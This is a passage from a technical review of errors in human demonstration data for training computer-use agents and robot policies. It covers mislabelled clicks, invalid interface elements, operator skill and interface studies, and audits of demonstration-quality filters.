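| Wrong recorded action | 37.6% | Search results for literature are already on the screen, but the recorded action is a swipe to the left |
| Unclear instruction | 24.1% | The task is to get inspiration from one artist's work, with no indication of where to find it |
| Several valid actions | 8.1% | The recorded action is typing the name of a recipe, so tapping the search bar first counts as wrong |

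The paper describes these percentages as shares of all examples, which would make about 70% of the dataset flawed, but its introduction puts the figure at about 30%. Even 30% looks high. The strongest of the three agents got 71.7% of the harder examples right under the paper's revised scoring, so all three can have failed on at most 28.3% of them. If the percentages in the table are instead shares of the flagged examples, flawed examples make up at most about 20% of the total, or about 27% under the original scoring. The filter can also miss errors, because an example passes if any of the three agents makes the same mistake as the person.

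Much of the apparent error came from the scoring. The original method compared the exact position of the agent's tap with the person's. When Leung and colleagues accepted any tap inside the same element, the scores of five agents rose by 6.9 to 11.5 percentage points, with no change to the data. Correcting the instructions and labels added another 3.1 to 6.2 points.

When an agent's action differs from the recorded one, that is therefore weak evidence that the person made a mistake. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) notes that Mind2Web, too, accepts only one path for each task even though several may work. Demonstrators also have different habits. Chai and colleagues noticed that the annotators for Android in the Wild tended to search for apps, while their own annotators browsed the app library. An agent trained only on the recordings Chai and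 colleagues collected matched 56.2% of the actions in Android in the Wild, compared with 76.3% for an agent trained on that dataset. Differences between old and new versions of the apps probably explain part of the gap.

### Errors added after the click

Some errors enter the data when a script processes the recording. Many datasets store a click as the element it hit, which a script works out from the coordinates. *Guides That Cause Actions* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these labels were wrong in a collection of successful attempts at web tasks. In one step, the accompanying text says to click the Reports menu, but the label is an item called Pending Reviews.

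Simple text-matching rules flagged 1,108 of roughly 2,500 clicks as suspicious. Three models from different companies then examined 465 of them, and a verdict needed the support of two:

| Verdict | Clicks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label names the wrong element | 225 | 48% |
| None of the listed elements fits | 128 | 28% |
| The label is right | 54 | 12% |
| No majority | 58 | 12% |

If the remaining flagged clicks are similar, about a third of all clicks in the collection had a wrong label. The original clicks were probably correct, since the attempts had succeeded. An agent trained on the labels would learn to choose the wrong element, but it could still learn the right action if trained on the coordinates instead.

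The screenshots in the same collection were taken afterwards, by revisiting the web address of each step, so they may not show a menu that was open or a form that was half filled in at the time. Gan and colleagues marked 59% of steps as possibly affected. Where something is missing, there is an imitation gap, because the demonstrator could see information that the agent can't get from the screenshot.

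Lists of interface elements are also unreliable. Engineers use them to teach agents where buttons are, and they usually take them from the code of the app or web page. Chai and colleagues found that these lists can include buttons hidden behind another layer of the screen. Their annotators spent about 3,000 hours removing such elements. The *UIPro* researchers used automatic rules instead. They discarded elements that lay outside the screenshot, covered more than 65% of it, measured less than 18 pixels on their shorter side or duplicated another element's box. They also discarded blank elements and text that character-recognition software could not find. The share of invalid elements varied greatly by source:

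| Source | Invalid elements |
|---|---|
| WAE (app screens, originally for design research) | 29.0% |
| MobileViews (app screens) | 24.5% |
| WebUI (web pages) | 14.4% |
| AndroidControl (human demonstrations) | 11.5% |
| MultiUI (questions and answers about interfaces) | 3.0% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 2.5% |
| Android emulator (system screens) | 0.4% |
| SeeClick-Web (web pages) | 0.2% |

These percentages describe how apps and web pages report their own contents, not human error. Most of the sources are collections of screens rather than demonstrations. The rules also remove some elements that are real but ambiguous as training targets, such as a large panel with several buttons inside it.

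### Machine-written annotations for comparison

Engineers can also have a model write training examples, which avoids human slips but introduces other errors. For *GUICourse*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave screenshots from about 13,000 websites to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model released in 2023. For each screenshot, the model wrote instructions and the single action that would carry out each one. The researchers checked a sample of about 400 of these pairs and found that about 55% were correct. The errors included wrong elements or actions, unreasonable instructions, and explanations that did not match the action.

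Annotators then spent almost 870 hours checking about 78,000 pairs, at roughly 40 seconds each. They corrected simple errors and deleted pairs that were hard to fix. This left 67,000 pairs, of which about 92% were correct. The researchers had sent back any batch less than 90% correct, so the result is close to their minimum.

The remaining 8% is similar to the 6.6% of recorded actions that Chai and colleagues' annotators rejected in their random sample, although the tasks and standards differed. The 55% comes from one early model, and current models would probably do much better. Agreement between models can also help. For *AMEX*, two models described what each button does, and the researchers kept only the descriptions on which both agreed. After people checked these, more than 97% were accurate.

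Machine-written tasks can also cause errors in human demonstrations. Chai and colleagues used a model to generate tasks for their annotators, and some did not fit the app. One was to search for electronics in a cosmetics shop's app, and another required a sorting option that a ticket app did not have. The researchers filtered out such tasks, but a demonstrator who receives one has to give up or do something else. Mismatched tasks may have caused some of the failures in Android in the Wild, since language models wrote some of its instructions.

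### When a model is the judge

Checking a large dataset by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use models as judges. A judge's mistakes matter most when errors in the dataset are rare. Suppose 5% of the steps are wrong, and a judge rejects 90% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be 9.3%, almost twice the true rate, and deleting the rejected steps will remove slightly more correct steps than wrong ones.

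Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Gan and colleagues' three models failed to reach a majority on 12% of the clicks, so those clicks can at least be identified as difficult. But if all three models misread an unusual icon the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. Leung and colleagues' reviewing model also saw the three agents' failed attempts. This may help it recognize a valid alternative, but it could also lead it to mark the recording as wrong when the agents made the mistake.

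Annotators also have to interpret the standard for what counts as an error. In some steps, Chai and colleagues' annotators accepted both the recorded action and the agent's choice, even though the two involved pressing different elements. A stricter rule would have produced a higher error rate from the same recordings.

### From an error rate to its effect on the agent

The harm depends on more than the error rate. One faulty step per demonstration in BridgeData V2 was enough to make a robot freeze, whereas in Chai and colleagues' check the agent's actions were correct more often than the recorded ones. That result would be expected if scattered errors cancel out, but the agent had also trained on the researchers' own, more carefully checked data, which may explain part of the difference.

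Training one model on the original data and another on a cleaned version is a more direct test. The *UIPro* researchers did this with 6.7 million examples of interface understanding, where the errors were invalid elements. They then measured how often each model could find the right element on the screen:

| Test | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| FuncPred | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| ScreenSpot | 55.7% | 56.4% |
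| MOTIF | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| RefExp | 43.5% | 45.8% |
| VisualWebBench, finding elements | 50.6% | 52.3% |
| VisualWebBench, finding where to act | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Cleaning improved all six scores, by 1.9 percentage points on average. Differences this small could partly reflect chance variation between training runs, though the consistent improvement is encouraging. The test measures whether a model can locate an element, so it doesn't show how much cleaning would improve the success rate on whole tasks. It also doesn't cover wrong actions by people, which may have a different effect.

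### Recordings without task boundaries

Every human demonstration in these checks started from its own stated task, so an inspector could compare the recording with the instruction. *ShowUI-Aloha* points out that recordings of ordinary work have no instructions or marks between tasks, so a model has to work out which actions belong together. The ShowUI-Aloha recorder has start and stop buttons and a box for naming each recording, but people are unlikely to use these for every small task in a working day.

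Cutting the recording whenever the person switches programs is an unreliable way to separate tasks. In one log that Zhang and colleagues print, a person double-clicks a Word document to open it, and the active window changes from the recorder to the file browser and then to Word within three seconds. The log assigns the first click to the recorder and the second to the file browser because it registers the change of window about 0.17 seconds after the first click. Cutting at each change of window would therefore split the double-click. It would also miss the boundary between two unrelated tasks in the same browser window.

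People often interrupt one task to work on another. Suppose someone filling in an expense report stops to answer a chat message and then returns to the form. If the whole recording has the label "File the expense report", the agent may learn to open the chat program halfway through. Cutting the recording at the interruption leaves an unfinished form at the end of the first part. If the processing script adds a "terminate" action there, the agent learns to report success before it has submitted anything. Pauses don't reliably mark the end of a task either, because a person who stops typing for five minutes may have finished or may be looking for a receipt.

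## Studies of the people who demonstrate: skill, interface and feedback

Researchers can tell from a log that an action was wrong, but seldom why the person took it. They learn more about causes by comparing demonstrators of different skill, or by giving similar people different equipment. Nearly all of these studies concern robots, and most involve ten people or fewer.

### Three levels of skill

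*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a dataset that later researchers often use for comparison. Six operators steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching video in a web browser, some from thousands of miles away. Two were experienced ("better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). In most tasks, each operator recorded 50 demonstrations.

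The researchers trained several kinds of policy on each pair's demonstrations. The table gives the results for plain behavior cloning, which uses only the current observation, and for a version with a recurrent neural network, which also uses information from recent observations. The two tasks were moving a can into a bin and placing a square nut on a rod.

| Task and operators | Average length in steps | Success without memory | Success with memory |
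|---|---|---|---|
| Can, better | 143 | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Can, okay | 181 | 72.0% | 95.3% |
| Can, worse | 304 | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Nut, better | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Nut, okay | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Nut, worse | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Better operators produced better policies in every comparison, but the size of the difference depended on the policy and the task. With the can, memory reduced the gap between the best and worst pairs from 27 percentage points to 7. With the nut, which requires more precision, it reduced the gap only from 37 points to 27. Memory probably helps because, as Mandlekar and colleagues point out, people's actions depend partly on what they did before.

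*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* apparently examined the same nut demonstrations. Its policies' success rates put the three pairs in the same order but were much lower, so a success rate depends on the training method as well as on the demonstrators.

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered the success rate of the policy without memory from 83.3% to 76.0% on the can and from 58.7% to 46.7% on the nut. It raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 99.3% to 100% on the can and from 66.0% to 73.3% on the nut. Adding the okay operators' nut demonstrations instead gave almost the same result, 74.0%. But 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator gave 84.0%, so the extra data would have been more useful if a better operator had recorded it.

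With only two people at each level, these comparisons can't fully separate skill from personal style. The success rates are also somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result.

### Changing how the robot looks to the operator

Beginners are easier to recruit than experts, so a display that helped them would be valuable. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, October 2026) tested one called PointHand. Operators use their own hand to control a simulated five-fingered robot hand, which has to pick up a mug and put it in a box. On screen, the robot hand often blocks their view of what is behind it, so PointHand can replace the picture of the hand with eleven small markers at the fingertips and finger joints.

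The study compared three renderings of the hand. The first showed its real shape, the second showed all eleven markers in color, and the third colored only the five markers on the thumb and index finger, leaving the others gray. Colored markers brightened when they came within 8 centimeters of the mug.

The researchers randomly assigned 19 novices to the three renderings. One novice reached the 45-minute limit on practice and had to withdraw, which left six in each group. Four experts, including the paper's first author, used the real shape. Everyone practiced until they had spent at least ten minutes and succeeded 20 times, and then made 100 attempts of up to 18.8 seconds each, for a total of 2,200 trials.

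The novices who saw the thumb and index finger emphasized succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 352 for those who saw all the markers emphasized and 320 for those who saw the real shape. They also reported the lowest workload of the three groups, and by most of the study's measures their movements varied least from trial to trial. The experts succeeded in 360 of 400 trials.

These totals come from only six people per group, and individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for the real shape and 17 for the emphasized thumb and index finger. The 20-point difference between those two groups is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to which novices ended up in which group. For this reason, Yamaguchi and colleagues present the collection results without statistical tests.

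They then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, repeating this with five random samples. Every group therefore contributed the same number of demonstrations, and none of them were failures. One version of the policy observed a point cloud, which consists of 512 points measured by a depth camera, along with the position of the wrist and the angles of the finger joints. The other observed the positions of the eleven hand markers and two points on the mug. The last two columns give the share of attempts in which the policy placed the mug within 400 steps, or 20 seconds:

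| Demonstrators and what they saw | Successful trials during collection | Policy observing the point cloud | Policy observing the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all markers emphasized | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger emphasized | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real shape | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

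The demonstrations recorded with the thumb and index finger emphasized gave the weakest novice-trained policy in one format and the strongest in the other. The researchers' explanation is that demonstrations need to be consistent with respect to what the policy observes. Operators who watch the thumb and index finger time their movements by them, and a policy that receives those fingers' positions as separate inputs can learn the same timing. The point-cloud policy could in principle work out the positions from the joint angles, but that is harder to learn. The problem resembles a mild imitation gap, except that the policy does receive the information, in a form that is harder to use.

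Other results fit this explanation less well. Policies trained on demonstrations recorded with the real shape also improved by 8.7 percentage points when they switched to observing the markers, although those operators had never seen any markers. Policies trained on demonstrations from operators who saw all eleven markers in color did not improve. Showing the operator what the policy observes is therefore neither necessary for a gain nor enough to produce one. The best support for the explanation comes from a stricter time limit of 200 steps, where policies trained on demonstrations with the emphasized thumb and index finger gained 15.0 points and those trained on demonstrations with the real shape gained 1.0.

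The differences behind the labels "weakest" and "strongest" are also small. Each percentage comes from 300 attempts, so the thumb-and-index group was behind the real-shape group by four attempts in one format and ahead by three in the other. The more reliable result is that switching formats helped the thumb-and-index group's demonstrations in all five samples. But those samples came from the same six people, so they don't show how six other people would have done.

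The two formats differ in more than the information they contain. The policy that observes markers uses a different neural network, and during testing the researchers used the mug's true position to help locate the two points on it. A real detector would be less accurate. The renderings also differ in more than the hand's shape, because the real-shape hand did not brighten near the mug. On a physical robot, the point-cloud policies for all four groups each succeeded in five to seven of ten attempts, but ten attempts per policy are too few to rank the groups.

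The comparison between experts and novices is simpler because both groups used the real shape and supplied 100 successful demonstrations for each policy. Policies trained on the experts' demonstrations still had a success rate about 14 points higher in either format. Discarding failed attempts therefore did not remove the effect of skill.

### Detours and pauses in beginners' demonstrations

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, studied recordings of 40 beginners who had been walking past a stand in a university building. After up to three minutes of practice, each person had one chance to use an Xbox controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar of topping and pour it over ice cream. Thirty-three succeeded. The researchers replayed the recordings in a simulator, where two robot experts labeled the inefficient parts and a third checked the labels.

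They call these parts sidetracks and distinguish four types. Exploration is trying movements in several directions without advancing the task, often at the start. A mistake is repeating a useless or harmful movement. Alignment is moving back and forth to line the robot up with an object, and a pause is at least one second without input. Sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time, with an average of 14.5 per person. The controller also influenced how people moved the robot. In 75% of the timesteps in which the robot was moving, people used only one button or joystick.

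The researchers argue that sidetracks are structured, whereas many algorithms treat human error as random noise added to good behavior. About 73% of alignments began and ended within 10 centimeters of a jar or the cup. This partly follows from the definition of an alignment, which must bring the robot closer to its target, but it still means that precise work near objects produces many of the corrections.

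The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. The researchers divided the task into seven phases and found that 52% of explorations and 59% of mistakes occurred close to a change of phase, but the paper describes "close" both as within four seconds of the change and as within a four-second window around it. An average demonstration lasts 84 seconds and has six changes. If each window extends four seconds in both directions, the six windows together cover up to 57% of the recording, and the results are about what chance would produce. If each window is four seconds in total, they cover at most 29%, and explorations and mistakes do cluster around phase changes.

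Structure in this sense also differs from systematic error. Sidetracks can cluster near the jar and still cancel out if people overshoot in different directions. Suppose the jar is 30 centimeters forward and 30 centimeters down, and people move in one direction at a time. If half go forward first and half go down first, the average command at the starting point is a slow diagonal toward the jar. If nearly everyone goes down first, a cloned policy will too. Pauses don't cancel out, because no opposite movement can offset them.

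Fang, Yu and colleagues did not train a policy, but *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, gives some idea of what a policy would learn. In that report, policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerkiness, which is roughly what one would expect if training averages out small tremors but not detours.

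The same report's collection logs show that novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements. Six operators who worked continuously went from about 180–400 successfully handled items per hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. The novices in the PointHand and ice-cream studies had practiced for between a few minutes and 45 minutes, so their results describe the beginning of a learning process that takes weeks and may not apply well to people who record demonstrations for a living.

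### Delay, touch and point of view

Some apparent clumsiness comes from the equipment. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports an experiment in which operators moved a simulated robot hand to a 2-centimeter target while the researchers added a delay to the controls. The task took about 13 seconds on average with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of delay, and about 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds. Operators who see the robot's movement late notice an overshoot only after it has happened. They then wait for the picture to catch up before reversing, so the recording contains a pause and a correction that a faster system would have avoided.

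How the controls are divided also affects how long a task takes. Operators using one pair of hand controllers for every part of a mobile robot took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick an item up from the floor and place it on a table behind the robot. The median was 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist automatically and the operator's headset steered the base and head.

Even experienced operators sometimes fail when the controls don't suit the task. In the same report, an experienced operator opened doors in 83.3% of attempts and wiped a whiteboard in 80% when the robot rigidly followed position commands. When the robot yielded to contact, both rates were 100%.

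*HapticWorld* (2026) compared policies trained on demonstrations from operators who could or could not feel the forces on the robot. The operators recorded the demonstrations in a simulator, and the researchers tested the policies in the real world. When operators had no sense of touch, the policies' success fell from 19 to 14 out of 20 attempts at opening a microwave, from 19 to 5 at wiping a whiteboard and from 16 to 6 at flipping a box. Operators who could not feel contact pressed too hard or too lightly. Pressing too hard pushed the simulated robot into positions that a real surface would have prevented and that the simulator had no data on.

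The operator's point of view can also make correct actions impossible to learn. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports a test in which a robot had to pick up a block with its nearer hand, but the block started outside the camera's view. When operators stood in the room and could see the block, the trained policy chose the correct hand in 50% of 30 trials, no better than guessing. Giving operators the robot's view barely helped (53%) if they already knew where the block was. When they first had to make the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly every time, and its success rate for the whole task rose to 60%, from 40% with the shared view alone. In all of these conditions, the operators needed instructions to search for the block, even though they may already have known where it was, rather than more skill.

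### Whether a better interface makes up for inexperience

Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, tested three ways of showing a humanoid robot's surroundings to the operator. One was an external view of the robot and its workspace. The second imitated a conventional robot-mounted camera with a narrow field of view. The third, which they call SPOT, was a wide, stabilized view from the robot that operators could explore by turning their heads, without moving the robot. Three experienced operators and seven novices each made 20 attempts at every task with every view. The table gives the average time of successful attempts in seconds, with experienced operators first and novices second:

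| Task | External view | Narrow view from the robot | Wide view from the robot (SPOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a dropped object | 21.3 / 28.1 | 23.9 / 35.8 | 16.0 / 21.3 |
| Fetch an object at the edge of view | 6.6 / 10.3 | 9.9 / 11.7 | 6.8 / 7.7 |
| Fetch two objects with both arms | 9.6 / 15.5 | 13.4 / 16.3 | 7.1 / 10.9 |
| Turn around and press a light switch | 16.9 / no successes | 15.7 / 19.2 | 9.1 / 12.6 |

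Novices were slower than experienced operators whenever both groups used the same view. But novices with the wide view were faster than experienced operators with the narrow one on all four tasks, so the choice between these two views affected speed more than experience did. The wide view did not consistently reduce the gap between the groups. In the two-armed task, novices took 53% longer than experienced operators when both used the wide view and 22% longer when both used the narrow one.

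The study uses "experienced" loosely. One of the three experienced operators had used a first-person virtual-reality system and the other two had controlled robots from an external view, so none had necessarily practiced with all three views. The researchers have not yet tested how the view affects policies trained at scale. Faster demonstrations often come from better operators, as in robomimic, but that does not prove that making the same operator work faster improves the data.

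*Bootstrapping Robotic Skill Learning With Intuitive Teleoperation* (Chu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a small study, found that operators' proficiency had almost no effect on their speed. Six operators used the hand controls of a surgical robot, connected to a simulator, to lift a cube and move a can into a bin. Lifting the cube took 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. In an earlier study with phone controls, the average was 14.3 seconds and the standard deviation 8.3, although the operators were different people.

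Robomimic's inexperienced operators, who also used phones, took about twice as long as the experienced ones to move the can. Precise controls that follow the hand may therefore remove much of the difference between beginners and experienced operators. Chu and colleagues' tasks were simple, though, and a harder one might have shown a difference. They also trained their policies on everyone's demonstrations together, so their results don't show whether the beginners' demonstrations were as useful as the others.

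Akash, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Hand2Robot*, trained a separate policy for each person and interface. Three adults aged 28 to 85, none of whom had used the devices before, demonstrated putting a cube in a bowl. They used a SpaceMouse (a small joystick that moves and rotates in all directions), then a virtual-reality controller, and finally their own hands, with software converting video of the hand into robot movements. Each person recorded 20 demonstrations per method. On average, the policies succeeded in 45.6% of attempts when trained on SpaceMouse demonstrations, 12.2% when trained on virtual-reality controller demonstrations and 86.7% when trained on hand demonstrations.

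Results with the two controllers varied greatly between the three people, while results with bare hands were similar. A policy trained on experts' hand demonstrations of the same task succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, so little of the gap between lay users and experts remained. But everyone used the three methods in the same order, with bare hands last, so they had the most practice with the task by then. The hand recordings were also processed further to produce new images from the robot's viewpoint and 80 altered copies of each set of 20 demonstrations. Akash and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison of whole collection systems, not of how easy the interfaces are to use.

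### Feedback to operators

Operators usually learn only whether an attempt succeeded. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives them written feedback after each attempt. A vision-language model tracks the robot's progress through the task from video. Separate software measures how jerky the movements are, how often the robot stalls, whether its commands approach their limits and how often the gripper opens and closes. A language model then combines these results into feedback on what went wrong, when, and what to change. After a failed handover, for instance, the feedback might suggest gripping the object at its edge to leave room for the other hand.

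The researchers first tested the system on 100 recorded attempts, of which experts had judged 28 to be failures. It flagged 24 of the failures and two of the successes. The system took 43 seconds to produce its advice, but if it started the analysis during the attempt, the advice was ready about 20 seconds after the attempt ended. An expert needed about 15 seconds per recording.

In the trial with operators, three novices controlled a humanoid robot. The only task that all three performed was passing an object from one robot arm to the other and dropping it in a bin, which each attempted 30 times:

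| Operator | Feedback on this task | Success rate | Average time | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 67% | 45 seconds | 8.2 |
| 2 | No | 53% | 72 seconds | 5.6 |
| 3 | Yes | 87% | 51 seconds | 9.4 |

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because only one person received feedback on this task. The two operators without feedback differed by 13 percentage points in success and 26 seconds in time, so a similar difference in talent could explain much of operator 3's lead. The system that gave the advice also produced the quality score. It apparently counted errors too, and an attempt was successful if it contained no more than three. Operator 3 may therefore have learned partly to satisfy the system's criteria. Narayanan and colleagues call the study preliminary and did not train a policy on the demonstrations.

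Guidance before an attempt has stronger support. The system in *EgoGuide* (2026) guides people toward useful starting points while they record demonstrations without a robot. The same users recorded one dataset with guidance and one without. In a pepper-sorting task, the policy trained on 200 guided demonstrations succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 10% for 200 unguided ones. Training on 100 guided demonstrations was enough to reach 50%. Guidance added an average of 4.3 seconds per demonstration. Since it affected only how a demonstration began, the improvement probably came from covering more varied situations rather than from more skillful movements.

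Differences between operators also appear when people correct a partly trained robot. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience each supervised a robot that was learning to hang up mugs, and took over when necessary. In the first round, two operators controlled the robot about 16% of the time and the third 35%. After three rounds of correction and retraining, the cumulative shares had fallen to 12%, 15% and 20%. The robots probably improved, but some operators may also have become more willing to let them continue. Correction data thus reflects each operator's judgment about when to step in as well as their skill.

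### Annotators in unfamiliar software

There are few comparable studies of people recording computer tasks. No published trial appears to compare agents trained on demonstrations by people who knew the software with agents trained on demonstrations by people who did not.

Researchers who build datasets usually try to avoid the problem by training their annotators. *UI-Vision* (2025) covers 83 desktop applications and used a team of 70 people, including annotators, quality reviewers and managers. All the annotators had degrees in engineering, computer science or related subjects, and they were trained on the applications before they recorded anything. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a similar team and preparation for 87 applications. Neither paper measured how the annotators would have done without training.

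*WorldGUI* (2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks, comes a little closer. Its makers divided ten applications among four annotators. To measure human performance, they later had each annotator do tasks in software that someone else had annotated, so that nobody repeated tasks they had written. But all the annotators had been trained on the applications, and none did the same tasks in software they knew well, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

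Wang and colleagues instead used a recording tool for non-technical users that runs in the background on their own computers. Annotators can review and edit a recording before they submit it, which lets them remove obvious slips but won't reveal shortcuts they don't know.

The robot studies are only a limited guide to demonstrations of computer use. Computer users seldom have to judge depth or contact force, and clicking does not require coordinating several joints. Exploration and pauses seem more likely to occur in computer demonstrations too, since someone looking for a setting will open the wrong menus and stop to read. In recordings of ordinary work, the same person may be an expert in one program and a beginner in another.

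The PointHand study suggests a way to test this. Researchers would assign the same tasks to people who know a program and people who don't, and keep an equal number of successful recordings from each group. They would then train one agent on each set and compare the agents' success rates, both in that program and in one that neither agent had seen.

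## Tests with deliberately damaged demonstrations

Real demonstrators differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which of their errors harm a policy. Researchers can instead damage clean demonstrations on purpose, choosing how many to damage and in what way, and keep a list of the damaged ones. A quality score then ranks all the demonstrations without access to that list. The researchers can then measure detection, which is how well the score separates damaged demonstrations from clean ones, and recovery, which is how much a policy improves when it trains only on those with the best scores. A policy trained on the clean demonstrations alone shows what a perfect filter could achieve.

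### An audit of seven quality scores

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) ran such a test in a simple simulator where a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A program with access to the exact position of everything supplied the clean demonstrations, but the trained policy received only a noisy estimate of the object's position. Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations in each of two experiments.

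The damage in one experiment was mild. Some demonstrations contained shaking, in which part of each error carries over to the next step:

e_t = φ e_(t−1) + u_t

Here e_t is the error at step t, φ is the share that persists and u_t is a new random error. The resulting motion looks more like an unsteady hand than independent jumps would. Other demonstrations had a rapid tremor or stopped about halfway through. The audit also lists a detour, in which the arm retraces part of its path and then continues. In the other experiment, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way to the goal.

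Five of the seven scores use only the recorded actions. The smoothness score is higher when the speed is even, the entropy score is higher when the actions are varied, and the length score depends on how long the trajectory is. The isolation forest score uses a standard method for finding outliers, and the ensemble score combines several features of the actions. The other two scores also use the robot's states. The nearest-neighbor score is higher for demonstrations that closely resemble a few others, and the trajectory alignment score is higher for those that resemble the average of the whole dataset.

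Bedi measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration gets a better score than a randomly chosen damaged one, with ties counting as half. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Length had an AUROC of 0.625 in the experiment with mild damage. This would result if a quarter of the damaged demonstrations were cut short and always ranked below the clean ones, while the rest tied with them, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

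To measure recovery, Bedi trained every policy on 150 demonstrations, so that no filter had an advantage from keeping more data. Each policy made 50 attempts, and Bedi repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, which change the sampling and training. Each success rate therefore comes from 150 attempts:

| Training data | AUROC, mild damage | Success, mild damage | AUROC, early release | Success, early release |
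|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
| Unfiltered | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Filtered by isolation forest | 0.968 | 71.3% | 0.543 | 35.3% |
| Filtered by nearest neighbors | 0.871 | not reported | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Filtered by trajectory alignment | 0.528 | not reported | 0.762 | 37.3% |
| Filtered by length | 0.625 | 56.7% | 0.500 | 38.7% |
| Filtered by smoothness | 0.478 | 70.0% | 0.244 | 27.3% |
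| Filtered by ensemble | 0.002 | 56.0% | 0.291 | 32.0% |
| Filtered by entropy | 0.000 | 41.3% | 0.469 | 30.7% |

Mild damage lowered success by 17 percentage points, and the best filter recovered almost all of that. Early release lowered it by 27 points, and the best filter recovered 12 of them. This is about 45% of the loss, not a third as stated in the paper. Bedi attributes the difference to shaking and tremor largely canceling out over many demonstrations, whereas early release is a systematic error. Truncation fits this explanation less well because it removes examples of the end of the task instead of adding random variation.

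The isolation forest detected the other kind of damage almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on early release, because early release barely changes the summary statistics of the actions. It does change the recorded states, which include the object's estimated position. Bedi chose the two kinds of damage to differ in this way, so the test's design partly explains why action-only scores fail on early release. The drop in success from each kind of damage is more informative than this failure.

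### Scores that prefer damaged demonstrations

An AUROC below 0.5 means damaged demonstrations usually get better scores than clean ones. With mild damage, entropy had an AUROC of 0.000, so it ranked every damaged demonstration above every clean one. The score treats varied actions as a sign of useful exploration, but shaking and tremor also make actions more varied.

Reversing this score would have produced a perfect detector, since the only mistake was the assumption about whether high or low scores meant a good demonstration. Someone filtering real recordings has no list of the damaged ones to check that assumption against.

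If a score ranks damaged demonstrations above clean ones, filtering by it increases the share of damaged data. For example, if 40% of the demonstrations are damaged and rank highest, keeping the top 60% leaves a dataset that is two-thirds damaged. Filtering by entropy lowered success from 55.3% to 41.3%, but the standard deviation across the three seeds was 20 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

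Skilled operators tend to move smoothly, which makes smoothness a more tempting score, but a robot can drop an object and continue just as smoothly without it. In the early-release experiment, the policy trained on demonstrations filtered by smoothness succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts, compared with 54 without filtering. This difference could be due to chance, and Bedi describes it only as part of a consistent trend among the reversed scores.

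### Why good detection did not guarantee recovery

Trajectory alignment detected early release fairly well, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in only 37.3% of attempts. Filtering by length led to a slightly higher success rate, 38.7%, even though its AUROC of exactly 0.500 suggests that it chose demonstrations arbitrarily. With mild damage, filtering by smoothness detected damaged demonstrations no better than guessing, but the success rate reached 70.0%.

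One reason is that AUROC depends on the whole ranking, whereas a filter's result depends only on which demonstrations rank above the cutoff. Suppose there are five clean and five damaged demonstrations, and the filter keeps the top five. If four clean ones rank first and the fifth clean one ranks last, the AUROC is 0.80 and the filter keeps one damaged demonstration. If the order is three clean, two damaged, two clean and three damaged, the AUROC is higher, at 0.84, but the filter keeps two damaged demonstrations. A filter can also discard clean demonstrations that cover situations found nowhere else in the data.

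In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi asked directly whether the best detector produces the best policy. This test used LIBERO, a more realistic simulator that models contact between objects, and the task was to put a bowl on a plate. Of 80 demonstrations, 64 contained an early release. Each filter kept 60, and each policy made 30 attempts with each of three seeds. Bedi added a score called gripper timing, which rewards late opening of the gripper, and made the ensemble an equal mix of that score and smoothness:

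| Training data | AUROC | Success | Standard deviation across seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 clean demonstrations | – | 93.3% | 0.0 |
| All 80 demonstrations | – | 3.3% | 0.0 |
| Filtered by ensemble | 0.761 | 91.1% | 1.6 |
| Filtered by trajectory alignment | 0.638 | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| Filtered by entropy, favoring uniform actions | 0.280 | 77.8% | 12.6 |
| Filtered by smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% | 30.7 |
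| Filtered by nearest neighbors | 0.712 | 58.9% | 41.7 |
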